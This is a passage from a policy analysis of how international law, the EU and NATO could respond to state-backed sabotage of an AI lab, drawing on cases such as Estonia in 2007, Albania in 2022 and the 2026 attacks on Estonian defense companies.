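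The EU has had a sanctions scheme for cyberattacks since 2019. The Council of the EU's *Russia's hybrid activities* describes another for those responsible for Russian hybrid attacks. The cyber scheme separates sanctions on a person from any finding that a foreign state is responsible. EU governments could therefore sanction the person who wrote the malware that overheated the chips before they agreed on who had paid him. But all 27 governments must approve each name, and anyone on the list can challenge the evidence in the EU's courts.

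### Countermeasures by the host country

A countermeasure would normally be unlawful, but the rival state's earlier unlawful act can excuse it. France might disable the foreign servers that the rival used for the sabotage, or suspend landing rights that an aviation treaty guarantees to the rival's airlines.

Countermeasures must meet strict conditions, which GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024) discusses one by one. They may target only a state that has already committed a wrongful act, and only to make it stop the act or repair the harm, not to punish it. They must be necessary, proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force.

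Corrupting the run would probably count as a wrongful act if it happened in France, because the French government regards such intrusions as breaches of its sovereignty. The British government does not accept that a cyber operation can break a separate rule of sovereignty. So if Google DeepMind were sabotaged in a similar way, Britain would have to show that the rival had used coercion to intervene unlawfully in its affairs.

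The victim also has to identify the right state, because a government that acts against the wrong one commits a wrong of its own. By the time the company finds the damage, the attack may be over, but France could still use countermeasures to press for compensation. Corrupting one of the rival's own training runs would be roughly equal in scale, but it would look like punishment, and France could not give back the lost time.

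A victim state must usually give a warning before it takes countermeasures. The Czech government accepts in its *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* that it must call on the responsible state to meet its obligations, announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice in urgent cases. Hackers could use a warning to move to other servers, so many cyber countermeasures would depend on that exception. The Czech government also holds that countermeasures do not require physical damage, which would help if an attack ruined an AI model but left the hardware intact.

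### The plea of necessity

A state that does not know who attacked it can't take countermeasures, but it may be able to plead necessity. The plea excuses a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. It fails if the state helped cause the danger, or if its response seriously harms another state's essential interests. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Lawyers often cite the bombing as an example of necessity, and that justification did not depend on Liberia having done anything wrong.

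Germany and the Netherlands accept that states can plead necessity in cyberspace. If engineers discovered that malware was still heating the data center on commands from a server in a third country, France could plead necessity and disable that server without knowing who controls it. France would have to argue that the data center is an essential interest, which is easier if hospitals or the armed forces depend on it. It would also have to show that no lawful step would work, and the plea might well fail on this point because the company could disconnect the cooling system from the internet. Necessity is less likely to cover the corrupted run, because the danger has usually passed by the time anyone notices.

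### Whether an ally may take countermeasures for the victim

Many countries lack the skills to disable a foreign hacker's servers themselves. On May 29, 2019, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, told a conference organized by the NATO cyber center in Tallinn that states not injured by a cyber operation may take countermeasures to support the victim. Estonia was the first state to take a public position on whether this is allowed in cyberspace, according to Delerue, who has compared the positions that followed.

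CCDCOE explains that the collective countermeasures Estonia proposes would be for cases in which diplomacy is not enough and force is unlawful, and that they would let capable states help weaker ones. Without them, an ally may bomb the saboteur's base if the sabotage is just grave enough to be an armed attack, but may not even switch off the saboteur's server if the sabotage is slightly less grave.

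France rejected the idea a few months later. Its armed forces ministry wrote that collective countermeasures "are not authorised", so France may not take them in response to a violation of another state's rights. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) quotes the passage.

The Nicaragua judgment is the strongest authority for the French view. The judges held that wrongs short of an armed attack could justify countermeasures by the victim, but not by a third state. Estonia's supporters can answer that the judges were mainly concerned with the United States' use of force. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission left the question open because it found too little state practice.

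Collective countermeasures could also become excessive. Each state judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and if ten allies each respond proportionately to the same corrupted training run, their combined response may be far out of proportion to the attack.

Supporters of letting allies take countermeasures can cite 2022, when states that Russia had not invaded froze its central bank reserves. Lawyers dispute whether the freeze was a countermeasure. Even if it was, the precedent is imperfect, because Russia owes every state an obligation not to invade other countries, while a rival that corrupts a French company's model probably breaks an obligation only to France.

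Other governments differ on collective countermeasures. New Zealand gave Estonia's position some support in 2020. In April 2022, Canada said it did not yet see enough state practice to call them lawful. A month later, the British attorney general said states could consider how the law might accommodate a victim's call for help. Denmark, Ireland and Costa Rica backed collective countermeasures in 2023, according to Schack.

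This looks like slow movement toward Estonia's position, but Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) still found opinion divided. A UN working group on cybersecurity finished its work in July 2025 without settling the issue. When the North Atlantic Council condemned Russian hacking in July 2026, NATO said it was ready to use "the full range of capabilities" in accordance with international law. France and Estonia can each interpret that wording to fit their own view of the law.

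France's view is especially important because Mistral is based there. France has publicly said that states may not lawfully take countermeasures on another state's behalf. If it is right, allies may not take them for France, and France would have to contradict its own position to request them after an attack on Mistral. It could instead take the countermeasures itself, using intelligence or software from an ally. *Countermeasures of Others* treats such support separately from collective action, but the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts disagreed on whether it was lawful. An ally has a simpler option if it finds the same malware in its own companies' systems, because it can then respond as a victim itself.

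### Investigators, response teams and intelligence

Practical help raises fewer legal problems, since a government can invite foreign specialists to work in its own country. Since 2023, NATO members have also had a system for requesting remote help from one another's specialists after a serious cyberattack. After the attack that destroyed the chips, allied specialists could help recover the malware and trace its origin.

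Few of them would know how to find a subtle fault in a model's training data. Most people with that skill work for Mistral's competitors or for public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. France could ask the institute for help without invoking any treaty.

The EU can send Hybrid Rapid Response Teams, groups of experts, to a country that requests them. It sent teams to Moldova before the September 2025 elections, according to EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026), a commentary from an EU research institute. The EU also has a Cybersecurity Reserve of private companies that help public bodies and businesses in critical sectors after major incidents. Those sectors include businesses that sell data center services, but generally not companies that run a data center only for their own use. A lab that rents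 out spare computing capacity could therefore have a better claim to this help than one that uses all its capacity itself.

The EU's solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is broader. If a member suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster, the EU and the other members must help at its request, and the help can include military resources. According to OSW, the EU's governments acknowledged in 2019 that members could invoke the clause in a severe crisis caused by hybrid activity. No member has invoked it.

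Unlike Article 42(7), the EU's mutual defense clause, Article 222 does not require armed aggression. But under rules adopted in 2014, a member may invoke it only if a crisis clearly overwhelms its ability to respond. The fire might count as terrorism, but French emergency services can deal with one burning building. The clause would be more useful if sabotage of a widely used model disabled hospitals and payments across a small country.

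A warning before the sabotage would help more than any of these responses. The US National Security Agency has had an AI Security Center since 2023 to share information about threats with industry, and in July 2025 the White House proposed a dedicated information-sharing center for AI security, but these efforts mainly serve American companies.

A lab in Europe would probably receive American intelligence through its own government, if at all. One partial exception is a 2015 directive under which American intelligence agencies must normally warn anyone, including foreigners, if they learn of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap that person. That could cover a fire intended to kill a lab's staff, but it would not cover a plot to ruin a model or wreck an empty data center.

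### The EU talks of autumn 2026

On September 16, 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed an "emergency security protocol" that any EU member could trigger to coordinate a response to sabotage, arson or drone incursions. The Straits Times' *EU's von der Leyen backs European Security Council and 'playbook' against sabotage* (2026) reported that she cited an attempted drone attack on Leipzig airport. Germany blames the attempt on Russia, which denies it.

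Defense ministers discussed the protocol in Brussels on September 28. The official agenda, the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026), listed hybrid threats under current affairs. The Insider's *EU weighs NATO Article 4-style mechanism to coordinate response to hybrid attacks* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the protocol should cover acts "under the armed aggression threshold". The corrupted run would fit that description.

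Ministers broadly welcomed the push for a stronger response, but the Irish minister Helen McEntee said there was "still a bit of work to do", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU debates need for NATO-style response to Russia ‘hybrid attacks’*. After the meeting, Kallas said it was too early to tell how the protocol would work, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Yüksek Temsilcisi Kallas, acil güvenlik protokolünün NATO'yla uyumlu olması gerektiğini söyledi*. The Cyprus News Agency reported that she also could not say whether a majority supported it.

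EU ambassadors were meanwhile holding closed talks about a hybrid attack that kills many people, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Officials had hoped to publish more detailed plans in October. In mid-October, Kallas was still calling on the EU to draw up the protocol, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It was still a proposal at the start of December.

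In its commentary, EUISS argues that the EU already has enough instruments and needs to combine them faster. It also asks who would prepare the options under the protocol and who would choose among them. Łukasiewicz-ITECH's *Hybrid Threats Accountability and Resilience* (2026), a Polish policy paper, had warned in July that adding more separate toolboxes risked "bureaucratic layering", and recommended a single system for attribution, sanctions, police cooperation and support for victims.

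The protocol might add little for France, which can already call a meeting at NATO. It would matter more to Ireland, which hosts many American companies' data centers but is not in NATO.

### Whether milder measures can deter

Critics doubt that such responses would stop a determined rival. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, criticized von der Leyen's plan for a European Security Council, saying that massive arms production and the will to impose consequences deter Russia. Her complaint also applies to the protocol. CSIS's *Enter Europe’s Cyber Deterrence* says some analysts believe that a timid Western response to Russia's occupation of Crimea in 2014 encouraged further aggression. It calls for Europe to compel Russia to scale back its hybrid attacks, partly through greater use of offensive cyber operations.

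Governments can impose milder measures, such as sanctions, sooner than they could use force, and with less proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival expects to lose 100 units if the allies use force and 5 if they impose sanctions. If it sees a 2 percent chance of force and a 60 percent chance of sanctions, its expected losses are 2 and 3, so the sanctions deter it slightly more because they are more likely. But neither threat would deter a rival that values the delay to a lab at 50.

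Sanctions can take years. The EU first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, partly in response to attacks from 2017. Allies can expel diplomats within days of an attack, but this does the rival little harm.

The allies could do more by penalizing the rival's own AI program. American, Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and their governments could stop them from servicing machines already in the rival's factories. If the rival expected to lose as much time as the lab did, it would gain little from the sabotage. However, Western governments already restrict many of these exports to China and Russia, so they have less left to threaten, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

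The allies could also reduce what the rival gains by helping the lab catch up. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, six times as many as Mistral used to train its latest model. If those chips were as fast as Mistral's and the work divided perfectly among them, they could repeat Mistral's two-month training run in ten days. In practice it would take longer, and scientists would have to give up their time on the machine. The lab would also have to find out how the saboteur got in, or the new model might be sabotaged too.

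## What allies have done after real attacks

No NATO member has invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack or an act of covert sabotage. Albania considered doing so in 2022 but did not. Targeted countries have usually expelled diplomats, closed consulates or asked for technical help, while their allies have offered sympathy and sometimes sanctions. The incidents since 2025 have been more violent and include a fire and an attempted bombing at two private technology companies.

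### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial away from the center of Tallinn. Rioting broke out, and for about three weeks hackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic, disrupting the parliament, ministries, newspapers and the country's two largest banks. The larger bank, Hansapank, had to close its online service for more than an hour and reportedly lost at least $1 million. The attacks damaged no equipment, and the websites recovered once the traffic stopped.

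Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Paet, accused the Russian government of the attacks within days, because some of the traffic seemed to come from its computers. Moscow denied it and refused to help with the investigation. A few months later the defense minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, conceded he could not say for certain that the Kremlin had run the attacks. Estonian courts convicted one person, a local student, who paid a fine of about $1,600.

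During the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, its defense minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, told The Guardian that no NATO defense minister would yet call a cyberattack a clear military action. Estonia sought technical help instead of invoking Article 5. NATO and several allies sent experts to Tallinn, and response teams abroad helped block the attack traffic. In 2008, the attacks prompted NATO's first cyber defense policy, and seven countries founded the NATO cyber center in Tallinn.

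A corrupted training run would do more lasting damage to an AI company than the 2007 cyberattacks did to the Estonian bank Hansapank, which was soon back online. But those attacks disrupted daily life across Estonia, and the government still did not declare that it had suffered an armed attack.

### Albania in 2022

On July 15, 2022, hackers encrypted files and wiped disks on the Albanian government's computers. Officials took the main portal for public services offline, a serious step because Albania had recently moved nearly all of those services onto the internet. The hackers had first got in about 14 months earlier, according to a joint advisory by the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Microsoft helped investigate and found that the attempted destruction had affected less than 10 percent of its customer's systems.

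Investigators traced the attack to Iran, which objected to Albania sheltering the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. On September 7, Prime Minister Edi Rama publicly blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. Albania was apparently the first country to break off relations over a cyberattack. Iran denied responsibility.

Rama later told Politico that his government had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. He had already said in September that the systems were working again and that the damage was minimal compared with what the hackers had wanted. He would have had difficulty describing the same damage as an armed attack.

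The North Atlantic Council condemned the attack and acknowledged that Albania and other allies held Iran responsible, but it did not blame Iran itself. The United States sent investigators, imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister, and later stationed a military cyber team in Albania for about three months. Within days after Albania broke relations with Iran, hackers struck again and disrupted the computer system that Albanian police use at border crossings.

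The limited damage explains Albania's decision not to request Article 5 better than doubt about the culprit does, because Albania had much better evidence than Estonia had in 2007. But Albania is also a small country that depends on its allies, and a failed request would have embarrassed everyone involved.

### Sabotage and drones since 2025

In *Estonia closes its border with Russia after officials blame Moscow for sabotage*, Burrows and Manenkov (2026) count more than 215 incidents across Europe linked to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The incidents include arson, sabotage, spying, cyberattacks and attempted murders. A senior European intelligence official they quote said the pace fell shortly after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and then rose again. The official thought Russia wanted to disrupt Europe's rearmament while it still could. The Kremlin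 denies running any such campaign.

Poland suffered two of the more serious incidents in late 2025. In November, an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, which carries supplies toward Ukraine. The Polish government blamed Russian intelligence and closed Russia's last consulate in the country. On December 29, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They disabled control equipment but did not interrupt electricity or heating. Poland's national cyber response team compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

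On August 4, 2026, a drone loaded with explosives turned up near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany, and specialists defused it, according to Associated Press' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). One of three drones linked to the incident reportedly hit a Ukrainian Antonov aircraft without exploding (Thomas, *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack, closes consulate and cultural center*, 2026). RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport* reports that the incident disrupted flights.

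Germany blamed Russia for the drone attack on Leipzig airport four weeks later. It said it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn, end the contract for a Russian cultural center in Berlin, tighten entry for Russian citizens and seek new EU sanctions. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said, "We are not at war, but we are a daily target of hybrid attacks" (Kottasová and Shukla, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for drone attack on Leipzig airport*). His distinction between war and hybrid attacks was political, like President Obama's description of the Sony hack as vandalism. A state that sends armed drones against an airport in peacetime has clearly used force, but Germany had little to gain from a legal argument about an attack that failed.

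On November 20, Russian missiles came down in eastern Poland. PRO TV Chișinău's *NATO, divizată în privința unui răspuns mai ferm la provocările Rusiei* (2026), a Moldovan account of a Politico report, mentions three Kh-101 cruise missiles but places the crash in Ukraine. *Treffen der Nato-Außenminister* (Bonse, 2026) places it in Poland. Missiles fired at Ukraine can stray across the border, so an ally that doesn't want to treat such a crash as an attack can explain it as an accident.

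Drones have also carried out deadly attacks on merchant ships in the Black Sea, off Romania and Bulgaria. Turkish citizens were among the victims, according to NATO diplomats cited by PRO TV Chișinău. The sailors' nationality does not by itself make this an attack on Turkey. Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty names the Mediterranean but not the Black Sea, so a ship in the Black Sea has a clear claim to protection only in an ally's territorial waters.

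### The attacks on two Estonian defense companies

The two closest parallels to sabotage of an AI lab happened in and near Tallinn in 2026. Both attacks targeted private companies with valuable technology, and Estonia blamed Russian intelligence for both.

The first company was Milrem Robotics, which makes unmanned ground vehicles, including some for Ukraine. On the night of August 15, someone set fire to a building it used. Firefighters quickly contained the fire, nobody was hurt, and the company said its supply chains were unaffected, according to h.ua's *Естонія назвала підпал Milrem Robotics у Таллінні російською диверсією і викликала повіреного* (2026). Latvia detained three of its own citizens within three days and handed them to Estonia a month later. Searches found data storage devices and items that could have been used to start the fire, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia’s security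 service says Russia ordered Milrem arson* (2026).

On September 29, Estonia announced that Russian intelligence services had ordered the August 15 Milrem Robotics arson, and summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires. The suspects were charged with damaging property, according to Großwald's *Estonia Attributes the 15 August Milrem Robotics Arson to Russia's Special Services* (2026). A court can rule on that charge without deciding whether Russia paid the suspects, so the claim about Russia rests on intelligence that outsiders have not seen.

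The Estonian government presented the Milrem fire as part of a Russian campaign in Europe, even though, according to BlackSeaNews, an investor from the United Arab Emirates controls the company. This is consistent with the idea that a building's location matters more than who owns the company inside.

The second company was Threod Systems, which makes drones and surveillance systems. Early on November 14, a group tried to break into its premises in Viimsi, just outside Tallinn. They meant to cause an explosion and set the building on fire, according to *NATO member Estonia to shut Russia border after 'sabotage attack'* (Silverman, 2026). The company's security staff intervened before the group did significant damage, and the authorities detained eight people.

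A day later, Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said the country had "clear evidence" that Russia's GRU was behind the attempt. He announced that Estonia would close its road crossings with Russia, which it did on December 1.

Estonia could act quickly because closing a border is normally lawful, but the closure may not prevent another attack. The suspects in both cases came from Latvia, according to Burrows and Manenkov, and Latvia's border with Russia is still open. They add that many people accused of such sabotage were recruited in Europe and have never been to Russia, and that some did not know whom they were working for. The closure also hurts Estonians, including a woman in the border city of Narva who was giving up her school job and leaving the country because her husband and elderly mother live in Russia.

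Estonian minister Hendrik Johannes Terras said that closing the border would help in combination with other measures. Tsahkna also wanted to make it harder to evade sanctions and to show Russia that hostile acts have consequences. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the closure as an "anti-Russian stunt".

An AI lab could learn more from how Threod was protected than from the border closure, because guards on the site prevented the damage. In late November, Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned defense companies to secure their sites, reveal less about themselves online and watch for people studying their buildings. Tvedt, a security executive at a Norwegian defense company, told the Associated Press that his industry had focused on protecting information for decades. AI labs have a similar habit, because the danger of stolen model weights is more obvious than the danger of an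 office fire.

The imagined fire at the AI company would be worse than either Estonian attack because it would kill several people. The motive would also differ. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said that Russia wanted to weaken support for Ukraine, so frightening the public helps Russia even if the damage is slight. A rival trying to slow an AI lab would need to do real damage, and might prefer that the public never found out.

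### The NATO ministers' meeting of December 2

NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels the day after Estonia closed its border. They could not agree on stronger measures against Russia or even on a joint statement, according to PRO TV Chișinău. Gazeta.pl's *"Rozczarowanie" na szczycie NATO. Sikorski zaapelował do sojuszników* likewise reports that the ministers agreed on nothing new.

In late November, Britain and several other allies proposed that NATO's ambassadors issue a formal declaration on Russian hybrid attacks, to warn Moscow and reassure the public. Two diplomats told Politico that the proposal lacked support, partly because the United States did not want to endanger peace negotiations between Russia and Ukraine. The two countries had met in Abu Dhabi on November 10 for their first American-mediated talks in nine months.

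NATO did better in July, when the North Atlantic Council condemned Russia's cyber activities by name. Foreign ministers had also agreed on active measures against hybrid attacks at an earlier meeting in Brussels, according to Ukrinform's *NATO ministers agree on "proactive measures" against Russia's shadow fleet*. Because a condemnation does not require an armed attack or commit anyone to fight, the failure in December was due to politics rather than legal thresholds.

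The ministers mainly disagreed about a Polish proposal to shoot down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine if they were heading for allied territory. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, asked his colleagues to send a modified version to NATO's military leaders for study. Some governments raised legal concerns and the risk of escalation, and NATO officials pointed out that debris from an interception could endanger civilians.

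US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he did not see why it would be controversial for Poland to shoot the missiles down by itself. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte replied that the allies had no consensus even on Poland acting alone. The legal objections are not obviously strong, because Ukraine has suffered an armed attack and may ask other states to help defend it. Most of the reluctance seems to come from concern about how Russia might respond.

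Rubio gave the clearest argument for caution when he warned that one successful act of sabotage could provoke the country it hit and pull it into the fighting. "And now you have a much broader war," he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *Rubio warns Ukraine war could spread to other countries* (2026). He thought a stalemate at the front was pushing both Russia and Ukraine to look for targets elsewhere. Ukrainian drones had recently hit Russian ships in the Baltic and the Mediterranean, so some allies worried about escalation by both sides.

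Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, agreed that NATO should not provoke Moscow but argued that it had to force Russia to behave less recklessly. If the allies did nothing, he said, they would signal that Russia could do as it liked. Three NATO diplomats made a similar point to Politico. Rutte answered that the consequences for Russia were already considerable and that the allies would not make all of them visible. Hidden consequences can still deter Russia, which knows what it has suffered, but they do little to deter another government considering sabotage.

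Turkey opposed a broad NATO response to attacks in the Black Sea even though its citizens were among the victims. Its opposition helped block a mandate for a larger NATO presence there. Turkey prefers to work with Romania and Bulgaria, and it wants to stay on good enough terms with Russia to mediate in the war.

Allies have disagreed about using force before. After Russian aircraft entered allied airspace in 2025, Polish officials threatened to shoot down intruders (The Moscow Times, 2025). Rutte argued that destroying crewed planes would make NATO look weak, according to Defense One's *‘Shoot down Russian, drones, period!’ Europe’s noisy effort to unify against Russia* (2025). Officials told Defense One the public disagreement was partly healthy debate and partly the disarray Moscow wanted.

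### What surveys and wargames add

In real cases, allies have several reasons for restraint at once, such as weak evidence, small losses and fear of war. Experiments can separate these reasons by changing only one detail of a story at a time.

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to an attack, varying the means the attacker had used. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the effects were the same. The legal test depends mainly on scale and effects, so the public seems to apply a different standard. If that carries over to AI labs, voters would be less willing to go to war over chips destroyed by malware than over the same chips destroyed by a bomb.

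The public may be more willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack if it kills people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain and Israel mock television reports of different attacks. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation. They traced this mainly to anger rather than fear. A corrupted training run is unlikely to anger the public, because it has no victims for the news to show.

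Wargames let researchers observe officials instead of ordinary voters. Schneider studied games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. The players, who included military officers and government officials, were generally reluctant to answer cyberattacks with conventional force. In 2017, EU defense ministers played a shorter game in Tallinn, in which hackers attacked an EU naval mission. The game was meant to show the ministers what decisions they would face and did not measure how they would decide.

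Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a larger crisis game, with 580 players, for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but teams confident in their own cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive attacks. The game was about nuclear weapons, but it suggests that a rival with a reliable way to sabotage a lab may be more dangerous than a lab owner who fears being hacked.

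None of these experiments tests the promise to help an ally. *Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks, 2021) comes closer, though the attacks in its scenarios were conventional. American respondents read about one country attacking another, and the scenarios varied whether the United States had an alliance with the victim. An alliance greatly increased support for sending troops, partly because respondents thought that breaking the promise would be wrong and would damage their country's reputation.

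European opinion is less encouraging for an ally that has been attacked. In *NATO Seen Favorably Across Member States* (2020), the Pew Research Center asked people in 16 NATO countries whether their own country should use force if Russia got into a serious military conflict with a neighboring ally. In the median country, 38 percent said yes and 50 percent said no. Support was 60 percent in the United States, 34 percent in Germany and 25 percent in Italy. The survey was done in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and opinion may well have changed since. But the question was about open military conflict, and people seem unlikely to be more willing to fight over a secretly damaged AI model.

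Answers about hypothetical attacks may not predict what allies would do after a real one. A researcher can tell respondents who carried out an attack, while a real government may spend years finding out. Survey respondents risk nothing by choosing war, and they haven't heard their leaders argue for or against it. Game players feel some of the pressure of a real decision, but they usually decide in teams, so 580 players produce far fewer than 580 independent decisions. An official may also be bolder in a game than at a meeting of the North Atlantic Council, or more careful because colleagues are watching.

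In the most useful missing experiment, researchers would describe damage to an ally's AI lab and vary three details: whether hackers or bombers caused it, whether anyone died, and how certain the government was about the culprit. Two versions of each detail would make eight stories, which researchers could compare by surveying a few thousand people. The survey would measure only what voters will tolerate, which may differ from what their governments can agree on in Brussels.

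### Two readings of the record

These cases could mean that allies will not act together on covert sabotage, whatever its legal status, or that no case has been grave enough to test whether they would. The table compares five of the attacks that victims publicly blamed on a state.

| Attack | Harm | Time until the victim blamed a state | Victim's main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian websites, 2007 | Temporary disruption | A few days | Sought technical help |
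| Albanian government, 2022 | Services offline, some data wiped | 54 days | Broke off relations with Iran |
| Leipzig airport, 2026 | Disrupted flights; explosives did not go off | 28 days | Closed a consulate, sought EU sanctions |
| Milrem Robotics, 2026 | Fire damage | 45 days | Summoned a Russian diplomat |
| Threod Systems, 2026 | No significant damage | 1 day | Closed the border |

These attacks killed nobody, and the most dangerous of them failed. Under the majority view of international law, none was clearly an armed attack. No victim asked its allies to invoke Article 5, so the allies have never refused. Rubio's warning about a successful act of sabotage implies that a government might respond very differently if the explosives went off.

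The table also weakens the common explanation that allies hold back because they can't identify the attacker quickly. In 2026, Germany and Estonia named a culprit within weeks, compared with more than six years for the Vrbětice explosions, but they still chose responses that don't require an armed attack to have occurred. Their evidence might not have persuaded all 32 allies, but both governments were confident enough to act on it.

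The argument that allies are unwilling is stronger than the table suggests. Sabotage at Vrbětice killed two people, and the drone attacks in the Black Sea were deadly too, yet neither led to a request for collective defense. NATO has said since 2021 that smaller cyberattacks may add up to an armed attack, but it has not applied that idea even after years of Russian hacking. Many of the 215 incidents in the Associated Press count were minor or not cyberattacks, so nobody can simply add them together. But a government arguing that Russia was waging a single campaign would have plenty of evidence.

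The absence of refusals is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that expects its allies to refuse will probably not ask for help. The absence of more serious attacks is also ambiguous, because saboteurs may be keeping their operations small for fear of Article 5. If so, the record would contain only minor attacks and weak responses, as it does, and would be little guide to how allies would respond to a major attack.

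The limited damage is the better explanation for why nobody has invoked Article 5, but it does not explain why the allies failed to agree on a statement in December, or why Turkey resisted a larger NATO presence after its own citizens became victims. Both suggest that fear of escalation and separate national interests would still be obstacles after a more serious attack.

For AI labs, past responses are most useful for predicting how allies would handle the mildest attacks. If a rival corrupted a training run, the host country would probably respond alone with expulsions or sanctions, provided that it discovered the sabotage and wanted to admit it. Past responses are much less useful for predicting what would follow a fire that killed several researchers in an allied capital, because officials in Brussels have never had to discuss such an attack just after the deaths, with the arsonists already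 saying who hired them.
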